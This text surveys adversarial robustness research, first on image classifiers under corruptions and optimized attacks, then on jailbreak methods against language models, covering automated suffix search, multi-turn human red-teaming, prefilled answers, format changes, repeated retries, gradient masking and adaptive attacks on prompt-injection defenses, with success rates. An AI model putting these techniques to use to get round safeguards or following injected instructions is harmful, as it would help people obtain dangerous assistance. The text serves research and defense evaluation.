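Yin and colleagues looked at frequencies to explain why hardening helps against noise but hurts against fog. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and make up its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and make up its fine texture. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, but the fine texture also contains clues to what they show. When Yin and colleagues kept only the high frequencies, ImageNet models could still classify more than half of the pictures, although people could hardly see anything in them.

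Corruptions also differ in which frequencies they affect. Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but it does the most damage to high ones because photographs have little content there. Many kinds of blur also remove or change high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low ones. A network trained on noisy pictures, whether the noise is random or optimized, learns to rely less on fine texture and more on broad light and dark areas. It then does better when noise or blur ruins the texture, but worse when fog alters the broad areas.

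Yin and colleagues tested this account by adding one wave at a time to the pictures. The standard CIFAR-10 model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained model made far fewer errors at high frequencies and somewhat more at the lowest. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same trade-off in another adversarially trained model. When Yin and colleagues confined random noise to the lowest frequencies, the standard model made less than half as many errors as the two models trained on noise.

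Their most convincing experiment involved no training on noise. They filtered the high frequencies out of each picture before it reached the network. Accuracy rose from 57% to 88% on pictures with glass blur, but fell from 90% to 82% on those with fog and from 82% to 69% on those with altered contrast. The filter alone reproduced the main pattern, so the dependence on low frequencies probably does cause it.

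The frequency account also led to a prediction that failed. If training on high-frequency noise protects against high-frequency damage, then training on noise with the same frequencies as fog should protect against fog. When Yin and colleagues tried this, accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies because photographs contain little there, but that it needs the low ones. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. So although the frequency account describes the effects of noise training well, it is a poor guide to fixing the losses.

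More varied training avoided most of the trade-off. AutoAugment trains a network on a mixture of ordinary image transformations chosen to improve accuracy on clean pictures. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast changes from the mixture because the benchmark tests those, and the network still scored 95% on both fog and contrast and 86% on average.

The waves can also be used as a simple attack. When Yin and colleagues added a single strong wave pattern to ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell below 10%, although people could still tell what the pictures showed. The change is more noticeable than a small perturbation, but it takes one query and no access to the model's parameters. Black-box methods that search for a small perturbation need thousands of queries.

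### Training against smaller changes

Many researchers concluded from results like these that adversarial training doesn't help with common corruptions. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) argue that earlier work judged the method by models trained for a different purpose. Researchers had used existing models hardened against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the standard limit on CIFAR-10, without asking whether a smaller limit would work better.

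A standard network scored 74.5% on the corrupted pictures in CIFAR-10-C, and the same network hardened against optimized noise of up to 8/255, the standard limit, scored 73.8%. Hardened at only 1/255, it scored 82.7% and lost less than two points on clean pictures. Training with a small L2 limit did slightly better, at 83.4%. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to a drop in accuracy on clean pictures as the limit grows, which lowers accuracy on corrupted pictures too. Ford and colleagues' model did gain from the standard limit, but it was a larger network with different training settings.

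Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, had found a similar pattern on a 100-category part of ImageNet. Training against small distortions generally raised average accuracy on common corruptions, while training against large ones often lowered it. Adversarial training therefore does not in itself weaken a model against ordinary damage, but the model that best withstands optimized noise is unlikely to be the one that best withstands bad weather.

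The gains have limits, though. On 100 categories of ImageNet, Kireev and colleagues' best adversarially trained model improved accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%. On CIFAR-10, every method they compared, including adversarial training with a small L2 limit, reduced accuracy on fog and contrast changes. Adding simple random noise to half of the training pictures gave 85.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, more than adversarial training achieved, although the benchmark includes noise of the same kind.

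Average accuracy across corruptions is a reasonable measure for an outdoor camera if the mix of corruptions resembles the local weather. It can be misleading when an attacker chooses the corruption, because a model that gains eight points on average but loses accuracy in fog may have become easier to attack.

### Attacks the model did not train for

Kang and colleagues tested how well training against one type of attack protects against the others. They trained 87 models and attacked them with ten types of distortion. Some were the usual L-infinity, L2 and L1 noise. Others warped the image elastically, changed it in the compressed form that JPEG files use, or added fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. They used gradients to find the most damaging version of each distortion, so the fog in these tests looks different from real fog.

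Accuracies against different distortions are hard to compare, because some distortions are harder to resist than others. Kang and colleagues therefore compare each model with models that trained on the distortion in question. For an attack $A$ at sizes $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$ and a model $M$, the score is

$$\text{UAR}(A,M) = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_k \text{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k,M)}{\sum_k \text{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

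Acc is the model's accuracy under attack, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against $A$ achieved at that size. A score of 100 means the model does as well as if its designers had known about the attack in advance. These are some of the results on the 100-category part of ImageNet:

| Trained against | Strength of training | Score against its own type | Score against L-infinity |
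|---|---|---|---|
| L1 noise | Low | 70 | 50 |
| L1 noise | Medium | 81 | 54 |
| L1 noise | High | 87 | 59 |
| Elastic warping | Low | 68 | 37 |
| Elastic warping | Medium | 81 | 36 |
| Elastic warping | High | 91 | 31 |

Stronger training against L1 noise also protected models better against L-infinity noise, but stronger training against warping helped only with warping. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, an earlier version of these experiments, the models trained most strongly against warping lost accuracy against every other attack type. No model did well against optimized fog without training on it.

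Some training does protect against a broader range of attacks. The earlier paper also compared training against L2 noise with the more common L-infinity training. The L2 models did slightly worse against L-infinity attacks but better against L1 noise, warping and JPEG changes. This held across the full range of perturbation sizes at which L-infinity training was useful. Designers who don't know which attack to expect therefore have a reason to prefer L2, though the paper tested only a handful of attacks.

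The size of the noise used in training also matters. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the same research, describes a model trained against increasingly large L-infinity noise. At first it also became more robust to L1 noise, but with further training it lost that robustness and gained nothing more against L-infinity noise. Testing only small or only large distortions could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether protection carries over. Kang and colleagues suspect that even their own results are too favorable. They cite an L-infinity model that seemed to withstand L2 noise until other researchers ran the search for a million steps. Their own searches ran for 200.

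The most direct evidence on simple attacks comes from Kang and colleagues' comparison of optimized JPEG changes with ordinary JPEG compression. As they strengthened training against the optimized changes, the models resisted those changes better but became less accurate on ordinary compressed pictures, though still more accurate than a standard model. They attribute the decline to lower accuracy on clean pictures. Ordinary compression distorts a picture only mildly, so a model that is less accurate on clean pictures also gets more compressed ones wrong. Beyond some point, stronger training against an optimized attack can therefore reduce accuracy against the simple version, even when both belong to the same family.

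### Larger networks

Most of these experiments used small networks, or pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* around a new benchmark, ImageNet-UA, which covers all of ImageNet and includes much larger models. The benchmark averages accuracy over eight optimized attacks that defenders may not train on. One attack, Kaleidoscope, overlays the picture with colored shapes.

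| Model | L-infinity noise | JPEG | Warping | Kaleidoscope | Snow | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training | 38.9% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 0.7% | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 34.1% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, L-infinity training | 57.1% | 52.6% | 26.3% | 8.1% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
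| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no hardening | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 16.1% | 4.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no hardening | 15.3% | 14.3% | 42.6% | 46.2% | 14.2% | 27.7% |

The three ResNet-50 rows can be compared directly because only the training differs. Hardening gave weak protection against unfamiliar attacks, and L2 training again protected more broadly than L-infinity training. Hardening also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by at least 20 points. It gave almost no protection against Kaleidoscope, the attack that looks least like pixel noise.

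The bottom two rows show that a model can do fairly well against unfamiliar attacks without any training on adversarial examples. ConvNeXt-V2-large got every picture wrong under L-infinity noise, yet its average was almost twice that of the ResNet-50 with L-infinity training. DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model from Meta, had the highest average in the table. Both models differ from ResNet-50 in size, design and training data, so we can't tell which of these raised their averages. Still, the results show that accuracy under L-infinity noise, the usual measure of robustness, is a poor way to rank models on other changes.

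All eight attacks use white-box access and gradients. Kaufmann and colleagues found that unoptimized versions did only moderate damage, similar to that from common corruptions, so the classifiers' low scores against the optimized attacks overstate the danger from someone who simply adds snow to a photograph.

The networks in the table are also image classifiers from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are not evidence of how the vision-language models of 2026, which take in pictures and text together, handle a tilted or foggy photograph. Engstrom and colleagues' method of trying ten random rotations and shifts would be an easy first test, because it works through an ordinary public interface and needs only ten queries per picture.

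## Do language-model safeguards that stop automated attacks also stop ordinary ones?

Chatbot developers train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons, crime or harassment. Anyone can try to talk a chatbot out of refusing, which is called jailbreaking, and researchers have written programs that search for ways to do this automatically. By 2024, the developers of several new defenses reported that these stopped nearly all of the automated attacks. But people using an ordinary chat window still got past the same kind of defense more than half the time.

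### How programs search for jailbreaks

The best-known automated attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a suffix, usually gibberish, to the harmful request. It uses gradients to find changes to the suffix that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help. This requires white-box access and a lot of computation. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a widely used set of harmful requests for testing models, reports that GCG takes 20 minutes per request on a high-end graphics processor, even for a small model.

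*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) uses random search instead. The program makes random changes to the suffix and keeps the ones that help, for up to 10,000 rounds. It doesn't need gradients, but the provider has to reveal the probabilities the model assigns to different next words.

Other programs have a second language model write the attack in fluent prose. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a black-box attack, the second model reads the target's refusals and revises the attack prompt. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), also a black-box attack, does the same along several branches and drops the unpromising ones.

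All of these are normally single-turn attacks, meaning the whole attack is in one message. People usually talk to a chatbot over several turns, but most defenses had never been tested against multi-turn attacks.

### People against four defenses

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, compared six automated attacks with attacks by professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it. They used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench and four defenses, all protecting Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Two defenses, RR and CYGNET, disrupt the answer when the model's internal activity looks harmful. LAT trains the model to withstand changes to that activity, much as adversarial training does for changes to pixels. DERTA trains the model to stop and refuse even after it has started a harmful answer.

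Each red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per request. If the attempt only partly worked, or a reviewer rejected the result, another person started over. The red-teamers saw only the chat, though they could adjust the randomness of the model's answers. Two of the programs, GCG and AutoPrompt, had full access to the model's parameters. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded.

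| Attack | DERTA | LAT | CYGNET | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 23.8% | 0.0% | – | 1.2% |
| GCG | 35.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| AutoDAN | 29.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPTFuzzer | 34.2% | 0.0% | – | 0.8% |
| Zero-Shot | 16.2% | 3.8% | – | 1.7% |
| PAIR | 29.6% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Any of the six programs | 68.3% | 10.0% | – | 8.3% |
| Red-teamers | 87.9% | 75.4% | 70.4% | 51.7% |
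| Red-teamers' mean time per success | 12.6 min | 17.3 min | 16.5 min | 13.9 min |

Even if a request counts as broken when any of the six programs succeeded, people did better by 19.6 points on DERTA, 43.4 on RR and 65.4 on LAT. The automated results also gave the wrong ranking of the defenses, since CYGNET looked stronger than RR against programs but people broke CYGNET more often than RR.

Li and colleagues didn't run the automated attacks against CYGNET, a commercial product. They took the 0% from the paper that introduced it, which may have used different instructions for the model. The 70.4% leaves out answers that red-teamers obtained after CYGNET had detected harmful content, because its public chat page would have ended the conversation at that point. Including them raises the figure to 77.5%.

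The red-teamers also attacked a model that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues turned 43 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology into open questions and gave the red-teamers 240 hours in total, with no limit per question. The red-teamers recovered answers more often than the six programs combined, by 25.6 percentage points. Their successful attempts took 20.5 minutes on average, and they succeeded less often than against any of the four refusal defenses. Li and colleagues suggest that this was because the red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity.

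Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a fair comparison of human and automated attacks. The people had limited time, while the programs had limited computation and ran with default settings, so a stronger automated attack could narrow the gap. The scoring didn't favor the people, since a language model checked every jailbreak that the human reviewers had accepted and rejected 6% to 12% of them, depending on the defense.

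A bigger problem for interpreting the gap is that the red-teamers, unlike the programs, were both human and able to hold a conversation. About 92% of their successes on the HarmBench requests took more than one turn, but nobody asked them to try with a single message, so we can't tell how much worse they would have done that way.

The defenses also caused problems for legitimate users. Several red-teamers complained that the models refused harmless questions or answered them with gibberish. One wrote of the models that "as a user, I wouldn't want to use any of them".

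### Defenses fitted to one attack

Li and colleagues left out defenses trained against a particular attack, so that no defense would score well just because it had been trained on the attack used to test it. The clearest example is R2D2, which the *HarmBench* researchers built by adversarial training against GCG.

Computing new suffixes from scratch for every training step would have taken far too long. The researchers instead kept a pool of 180 attacked requests. At each step they picked eight, improved their suffixes slightly against the current version of the model, and trained the model on the result. After 500 steps, which took 16 hours on eight graphics processors, the suffixes had been adapting to the model for as long as the model had been adapting to them. The training combined two penalties:

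$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log(1-p_{\text{comply}}), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_{\text{refuse}}$$

Here $p_{\text{comply}}$ is the probability that the model produces the agreeable opening that GCG optimizes for, and $p_{\text{refuse}}$ is the probability that it gives a fixed refusal. The first penalty is 2.3 when $p_{\text{comply}}$ is 0.9 and about 0.1 when $p_{\text{comply}}$ is 0.1. A third term, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

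GCG, the attack R2D2 was trained against, succeeded 5.9% of the time on R2D2, compared with about 30% on the next most robust models. The training also reduced the success of every other attack in the comparison, but by less for attacks that didn't resemble GCG. Andriushchenko and colleagues then designed an attack specifically for R2D2. The table combines their results with the earlier ones.

| Attack on R2D2 | Success rate |
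|---|---|
| GCG, the attack used in training | 6% |
| PAIR | 48% |
| TAP | 61% |
| Handwritten prompt | 8% |
| Handwritten prompt with a searched suffix | 12% |
| Handwritten prompt in a different format | 90% |
| The different format with a searched suffix | 100% |

The first three rows come from *HarmBench*, which used different requests and a different judge, so small differences between those rows and the rest are not meaningful. The jump from 8% to 90% is meaningful because both figures come from the same experiment. R2D2 had learned to refuse one structure, a request followed by a suffix. Andriushchenko and colleagues suspected this and reached 90% without gradients or search by changing the structure to include an example for the model to imitate.

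R2D2 training may not have caused this vulnerability. The paper reports no figure for the same prompt on the model before training, which may have been just as vulnerable. But the result does show that a 6% success rate under GCG was a poor guide to how well the next attack would work. The same prompt format worked less well on Meta's Llama-2-Chat models, which resisted a handwritten prompt completely. Attacks on them succeeded only when the attackers added a suffix found by automated search and reused suffixes that had worked on easier requests. An attacker who tried only GCG on R2D2, or only a handwritten prompt on Llama-2-Chat, would have thought the model was safe.

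Filters that look for gibberish are even more narrowly fitted. Such a filter uses a language model to calculate a message's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Each term is the log of the probability that the language model assigns to a token, given the tokens before it. Suppose the model assigns each token of an ordinary sentence a probability of one in 20, and each token of a GCG suffix one in 5,000. The perplexities are then 20 and 5,000, and any threshold between them separates the two.

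A filter like this can be excellent against GCG but useless against someone who writes normal English, because it has to let normal English through. It might have caught a few of the red-teamers' messages in Li and colleagues' experiment, since some of those messages buried a request among odd symbols, but a series of polite questions would not have triggered it. Automated attacks can also use fluent text. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe two search methods from 2023 that look for low-perplexity text, as well as methods that use a language model to write the attack.

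### Rewording and trying again

The two simplest responses to a refusal are to rephrase the request and to send it again. Chatbots usually generate replies with some randomness, so a message that fails once may work later.

Andriushchenko and colleagues cite results for an attack called Persuasive Adversarial Prompts, in which a language model rephrases the request to make it more persuasive. Against the smallest Llama-2-Chat model, it succeeded on 46% of requests with one try and 92% with ten. GCG, which optimizes a suffix using full access to the model's parameters, succeeded on 54% against the same model.

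If every try had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries would be

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.46$ and ten tries, the formula gives 99.8%. The real figure was 92%, so the tries weren't independent. The model probably refused some requests however the attacker phrased them, while others took only one or two attempts. The formula is still useful for showing how repeated tries can make up for a low success rate. If the tries were independent, a jailbreak with a 1% success rate would have a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 tries.

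The number of tries an attack needs is therefore a better measure of a safeguard than whether the attack ever works. Some providers' interfaces have let customers prefill an answer, which means writing its opening for the model to continue. By combining prefilling with a handwritten prompt, Andriushchenko and colleagues broke Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, on every request within ten tries, while Claude 2.1 took up to 100. Their automated judge wrongly counted about a fifth of the answers from Claude 2.1 as successes, so the attack on that model was weaker than even this figure suggests. A provider that watches for repeated refusals can much more easily notice a customer who fails 99 times than one who fails nine times. Li and colleagues did not limit the number of messages within the 30 minutes, but suggest that future defenses could.

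### Is a conversation just more tries?

Multi-turn attacks may work mainly because each message is another chance to succeed. If so, a program that sent the same number of separate messages would work just as well.

Li and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with this. They published 2,912 of the red-teamers' messages, from 537 successful conversations, or between five and six per success. GCG can take 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, by Nasr and colleagues' count. The red-teamers must have sent other messages in attempts they abandoned, but a person can't type more than a few dozen in half an hour. If success depended on the number of tries, GCG should have easily outperformed the red-teamers.

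For attack programs that hold conversations with their target, the answer depends on the program. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five of these programs under two budgets. The larger budget allowed up to 50 exchanges and each program's original settings. The smaller one allowed ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The researchers scored the results both with each program's own judge and by requiring three automated judges to agree.

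| Program | GPT-4o, large budget | GPT-4o, small budget | GPT-4o, small budget, three judges | GPT-5, large budget | GPT-5, small budget | GPT-5, small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
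| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |

The last three programs owe much of their success to the extra tries they get by backing up or starting over. Under the smaller budget, they lost between 12 and 36 points on the four models tested. Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually, hardly changed. Foot-In-The-Door also kept most of its score under the smaller budget, but it scored lower under the stricter judging because its own judge had counted many weak answers as successes.

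Zhang and colleagues didn't compare a ten-message conversation with ten separate messages that had the same goal, which would settle the matter. *MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer. It compares conversations with single adversarial prompts written for the same harmful goals, allows one attempt at each, and finds that the conversations succeed more often. But one attempt at a conversation can include up to six messages, so the conversations had more chances to succeed.

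A result in *David vs. Goliath* (2026) favors the rival reading. Researchers trained a language model to manipulate another AI system that could use tools. On the hardest tasks, the attacker's peak success rate was 77.4% with up to three turns and 73.1% with a single, longer message. But the attacker had practiced extensively during training, so it may have already done the trial and error that a person in a chat window has to do during the conversation.

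The advantage of multi-turn attacks can also come almost entirely from one trick. *APort Vault* (2026) covers attempts to make AI agents send payments they shouldn't. Attacks with forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn ones. The other six categories combined had 9 successes in about 36,000 single-turn attempts and 18 in about 34,000 multi-turn ones. Extra turns did little for attacks other than forged receipts, so an average over all seven categories would overstate how much conversation helps the rest.

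Extra tries therefore explain much of the success of some programs, but probably not the success of Li and colleagues' red-teamers or of Crescendo, both of which write each message in response to the model's last answer. Zhang and colleagues found that how a program writes its prompts mattered more than how it retries or revises them, and the two programs that based each message on the conversation so far did best under the strictest conditions.

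### Commercial models in 2026

Li and colleagues tested research defenses on a small model. In May 2026, the network equipment company Cisco published a much larger comparison of commercial models. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, sent 2,006 single-turn attacks to each of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and 6,986 multi-turn attacks to the 15 models in total. These are some of the success rates:

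| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro resisted single-turn attacks better than Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, but multi-turn attacks succeeded nine times as often on Gemini as on Nova. Single-turn and multi-turn success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models. Cisco had earlier tested eight models with downloadable weights and found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones (SiliconANGLE, *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe*, 2026).

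The Nova results show that the two columns don't isolate the effect of conversation. All three Nova models had far lower attack success rates in the multi-turn tests than in the single-turn tests. But an attacker who can send several messages can always stop after the first, so extra turns can't make the best attack less successful on the same requests with the same methods. The tests must therefore have differed in their requests, methods or scoring. Conley and Chang call their design comparative, not causal.

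The multi-turn figures are also less precise than 6,986 independent attacks would make them, because the attacks came from 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model, and attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, though gaps like Gemini's are far too large to be chance.

The single-turn test included simple rewording, which Cisco calls "soft paraphrase." It succeeded 29% of the time across the 15 models, the second-highest rate of any attack type. Cisco had deliberately included prompts that tend to work, so this isn't the rate an ordinary user would get. It also tested the models without the extra filters that many companies add. Cisco sells products for protecting AI systems.

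Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning setting, which makes the model work through a problem before answering, halved the success rate of the same multi-turn attacks. This was one of the biggest differences, but if the provider offered both configurations, an attacker would choose the one without reasoning.

Some models still fail against attacks that take hardly any work. In *Security Stress Test*, a paper for the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three attacks succeeded almost every time.

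| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that someone had posted for an earlier model | 100% | 15 minutes | The user's message |
| A claim to have special authorization | 99.6% | 45 minutes | Also the developer's instructions to the model |
| A prefilled answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes | Also the opening of the answer |

The attack that required the least time and access was also the most successful. It had circulated on social media as an attack on DeepSeek-V3.2 and worked on the new model without changes. Struppek and colleagues point out that the developer can't repair copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

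In November 2026, FAR.AI found much the same in Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers prefilled its answers with the same short text each time. Prefilling was already a known type of attack when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Andriushchenko and colleagues had shown in 2024 that it worked on every Claude model they tried.

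The best safeguards do better than those of the DeepSeek and Kimi models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that when FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack. The DeepSeek and Kimi tests still show that a high refusal rate on direct requests is weak evidence that a model can resist attacks, since both models scored almost perfectly on that measure but failed against a static attack that anyone can copy.

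### Does a professional red-teamer count as cheap?

Li and colleagues describe human red-teaming as orders of magnitude more costly than automated attacks, and *M2S* (2025) calls expert multi-turn jailbreaks time-consuming and expensive to carry out at scale. If so, the CYGNET result would show only that one costly attack succeeded where another had failed, and would be weak evidence about ordinary users.

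Both descriptions are from the point of view of an evaluator, who has to attack hundreds of requests. At 30 minutes each, 240 requests take 120 hours of skilled work per defense, before anyone repeats or reviews an attempt. An attacker may want only one answer, which takes about a quarter of an hour at the average times Li and colleagues measured. This requires no special hardware and no more access than any customer has. GCG needs 20 minutes on an expensive processor, plus the model's parameters.

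The red-teamers' skill is harder to dismiss. Most had tested at least three leading language models before the models were released, and all had training in the methods. The experiment included no beginners, so the 70.4% is not an estimate of what a beginner would achieve. FAR.AI's times for the DeepSeek attacks have the same limitation, since they come from people who break models professionally. A beginner might take much longer than 45 minutes to come up with a false identity that works, or might give up.

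But a beginner doesn't have to invent an attack that somebody else has published. Smartcard evaluators, who score the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition, would rate the red-teamers' attacks as hard to discover but easy to repeat. Li and colleagues released most of their successful conversations for research, without the models' answers and the most sensitive material. *M2S* describes ways of condensing a successful conversation into a single message, so that the attacker doesn't have to respond to the model. The old DeepSeek jailbreak had already gone through this process on social media, and using it took 15 minutes.

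How fast that happens depends on how specific the jailbreak is. A jailbreak that works only for a particular request on a particular model saves the next attacker little work, and many of the red-teamers' conversations may be like this. The red-teamers reported that tricks that worked well on CYGNET failed almost completely on LAT. A universal jailbreak, like the ones for DeepSeek and Kimi, saves the next attacker nearly all the work.

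## Do defenses that stop cheap attacks hold against determined attackers?

Other defenses stop attacks that take little effort but fail against an attacker who puts in more work. Researchers studying image classifiers encountered this problem first, and it misled them for years because the defenses had excellent results in their designers' own tests.

### Training against a one-step attack

Adversarial training has to attack every training picture many times over, so researchers first tried it with the fastest attack they had. The fast gradient sign method calculates the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full limit, in whichever direction increases the model's error:

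$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

A multi-step attack takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, so 20 steps need about 20 times as much computation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* compares three copies of a CIFAR-10 network under changes of up to 8/255 per pixel:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
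|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On one-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On multi-step attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The second network was more accurate on pictures altered by the one-step attack than on ordinary ones, which should have aroused suspicion because an attack isn't supposed to make a picture easier to classify. The 20-step attack fooled it every time. Anyone who tested only with the one-step attack would have ranked it far above the third network, the only one with any real resistance.

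In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that a network trained on pictures from a one-step attack learns to bend its error surface around each picture so that the gradient points toward a harmless change. This reduces its errors on the attack's pictures without making it resist all small changes. One-step attacks on these networks produced pictures that even undefended networks classified easily.

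On ImageNet, a one-step attack with full access to a hardened network's parameters caused errors on 26.6% of pictures. An attacker without that access caused errors on more of them, 36.3%, by altering the pictures to fool a different, undefended network.

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, added penalties aimed at this false robustness, and their single-step training then did about as well as multi-step training. Using a cheap attack in training was therefore not the problem in itself.

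### Blocking the search without removing the attack

Researchers call this gradient masking. As a toy example, suppose a model classifies pictures only by their average brightness, from 0 to 1, and labels a picture "day" if its brightness is above 0.55. A night picture has a brightness of 0.52, and the attacker may change that by up to 0.05. The attacker can tell from the gradient that brightening the picture helps, so they raise its brightness to 0.56, and the model wrongly labels it "day".

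Now the designer rounds the brightness to the nearest tenth before the model receives it. The model receives 0.5 even after a tiny change, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the brightness. But 0.56 rounds to 0.6, and the model still outputs "day". Values in a fifth of the permitted range still cause the error, so ten random guesses would find one 89% of the time. As *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains, such a defense makes a successful change harder to find but doesn't remove it.

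An attacker who knows about the rounding can do better than guess. A rounded number is close to the original, so the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. If $g$ is the rounding and $f$ the model,

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used this and related methods on nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven hid the gradient. The attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits each defense's designers had set. The table gives some of the accuracies under attack.

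| Defense | Designers' test | Athalye and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding brightness in steps (CIFAR-10) | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the picture with a generative model (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |
| Multi-step adversarial training alone (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 47% |

Adding the recoding to adversarial training made the network weaker than adversarial training alone, because the network had trained against an attack that the recoding severely weakened. The designers of the resizing defense had considered an attack that covered more of the random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples of those choices, which reduced accuracy to zero.

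Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that would have exposed many of these defenses: a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, random guessing succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail, or a black-box attack beats a white-box one. The brightness defense showed the last sign in its designers' own experiments. A black-box attack, using pictures altered to fool another network, cut its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

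Researchers then began treating the list of signs as a test that defenses could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that some defenses that mask gradients show none of the signs, so finding none is inconclusive.

### Twelve defenses for language models

By 2025, developers of language-model defenses were repeating the mistake with weaker tests. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with methods adapted to it. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

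Some of the defenses target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it will follow them instead of the user's. The agent tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks.

| How the defense works | Defenses | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
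| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
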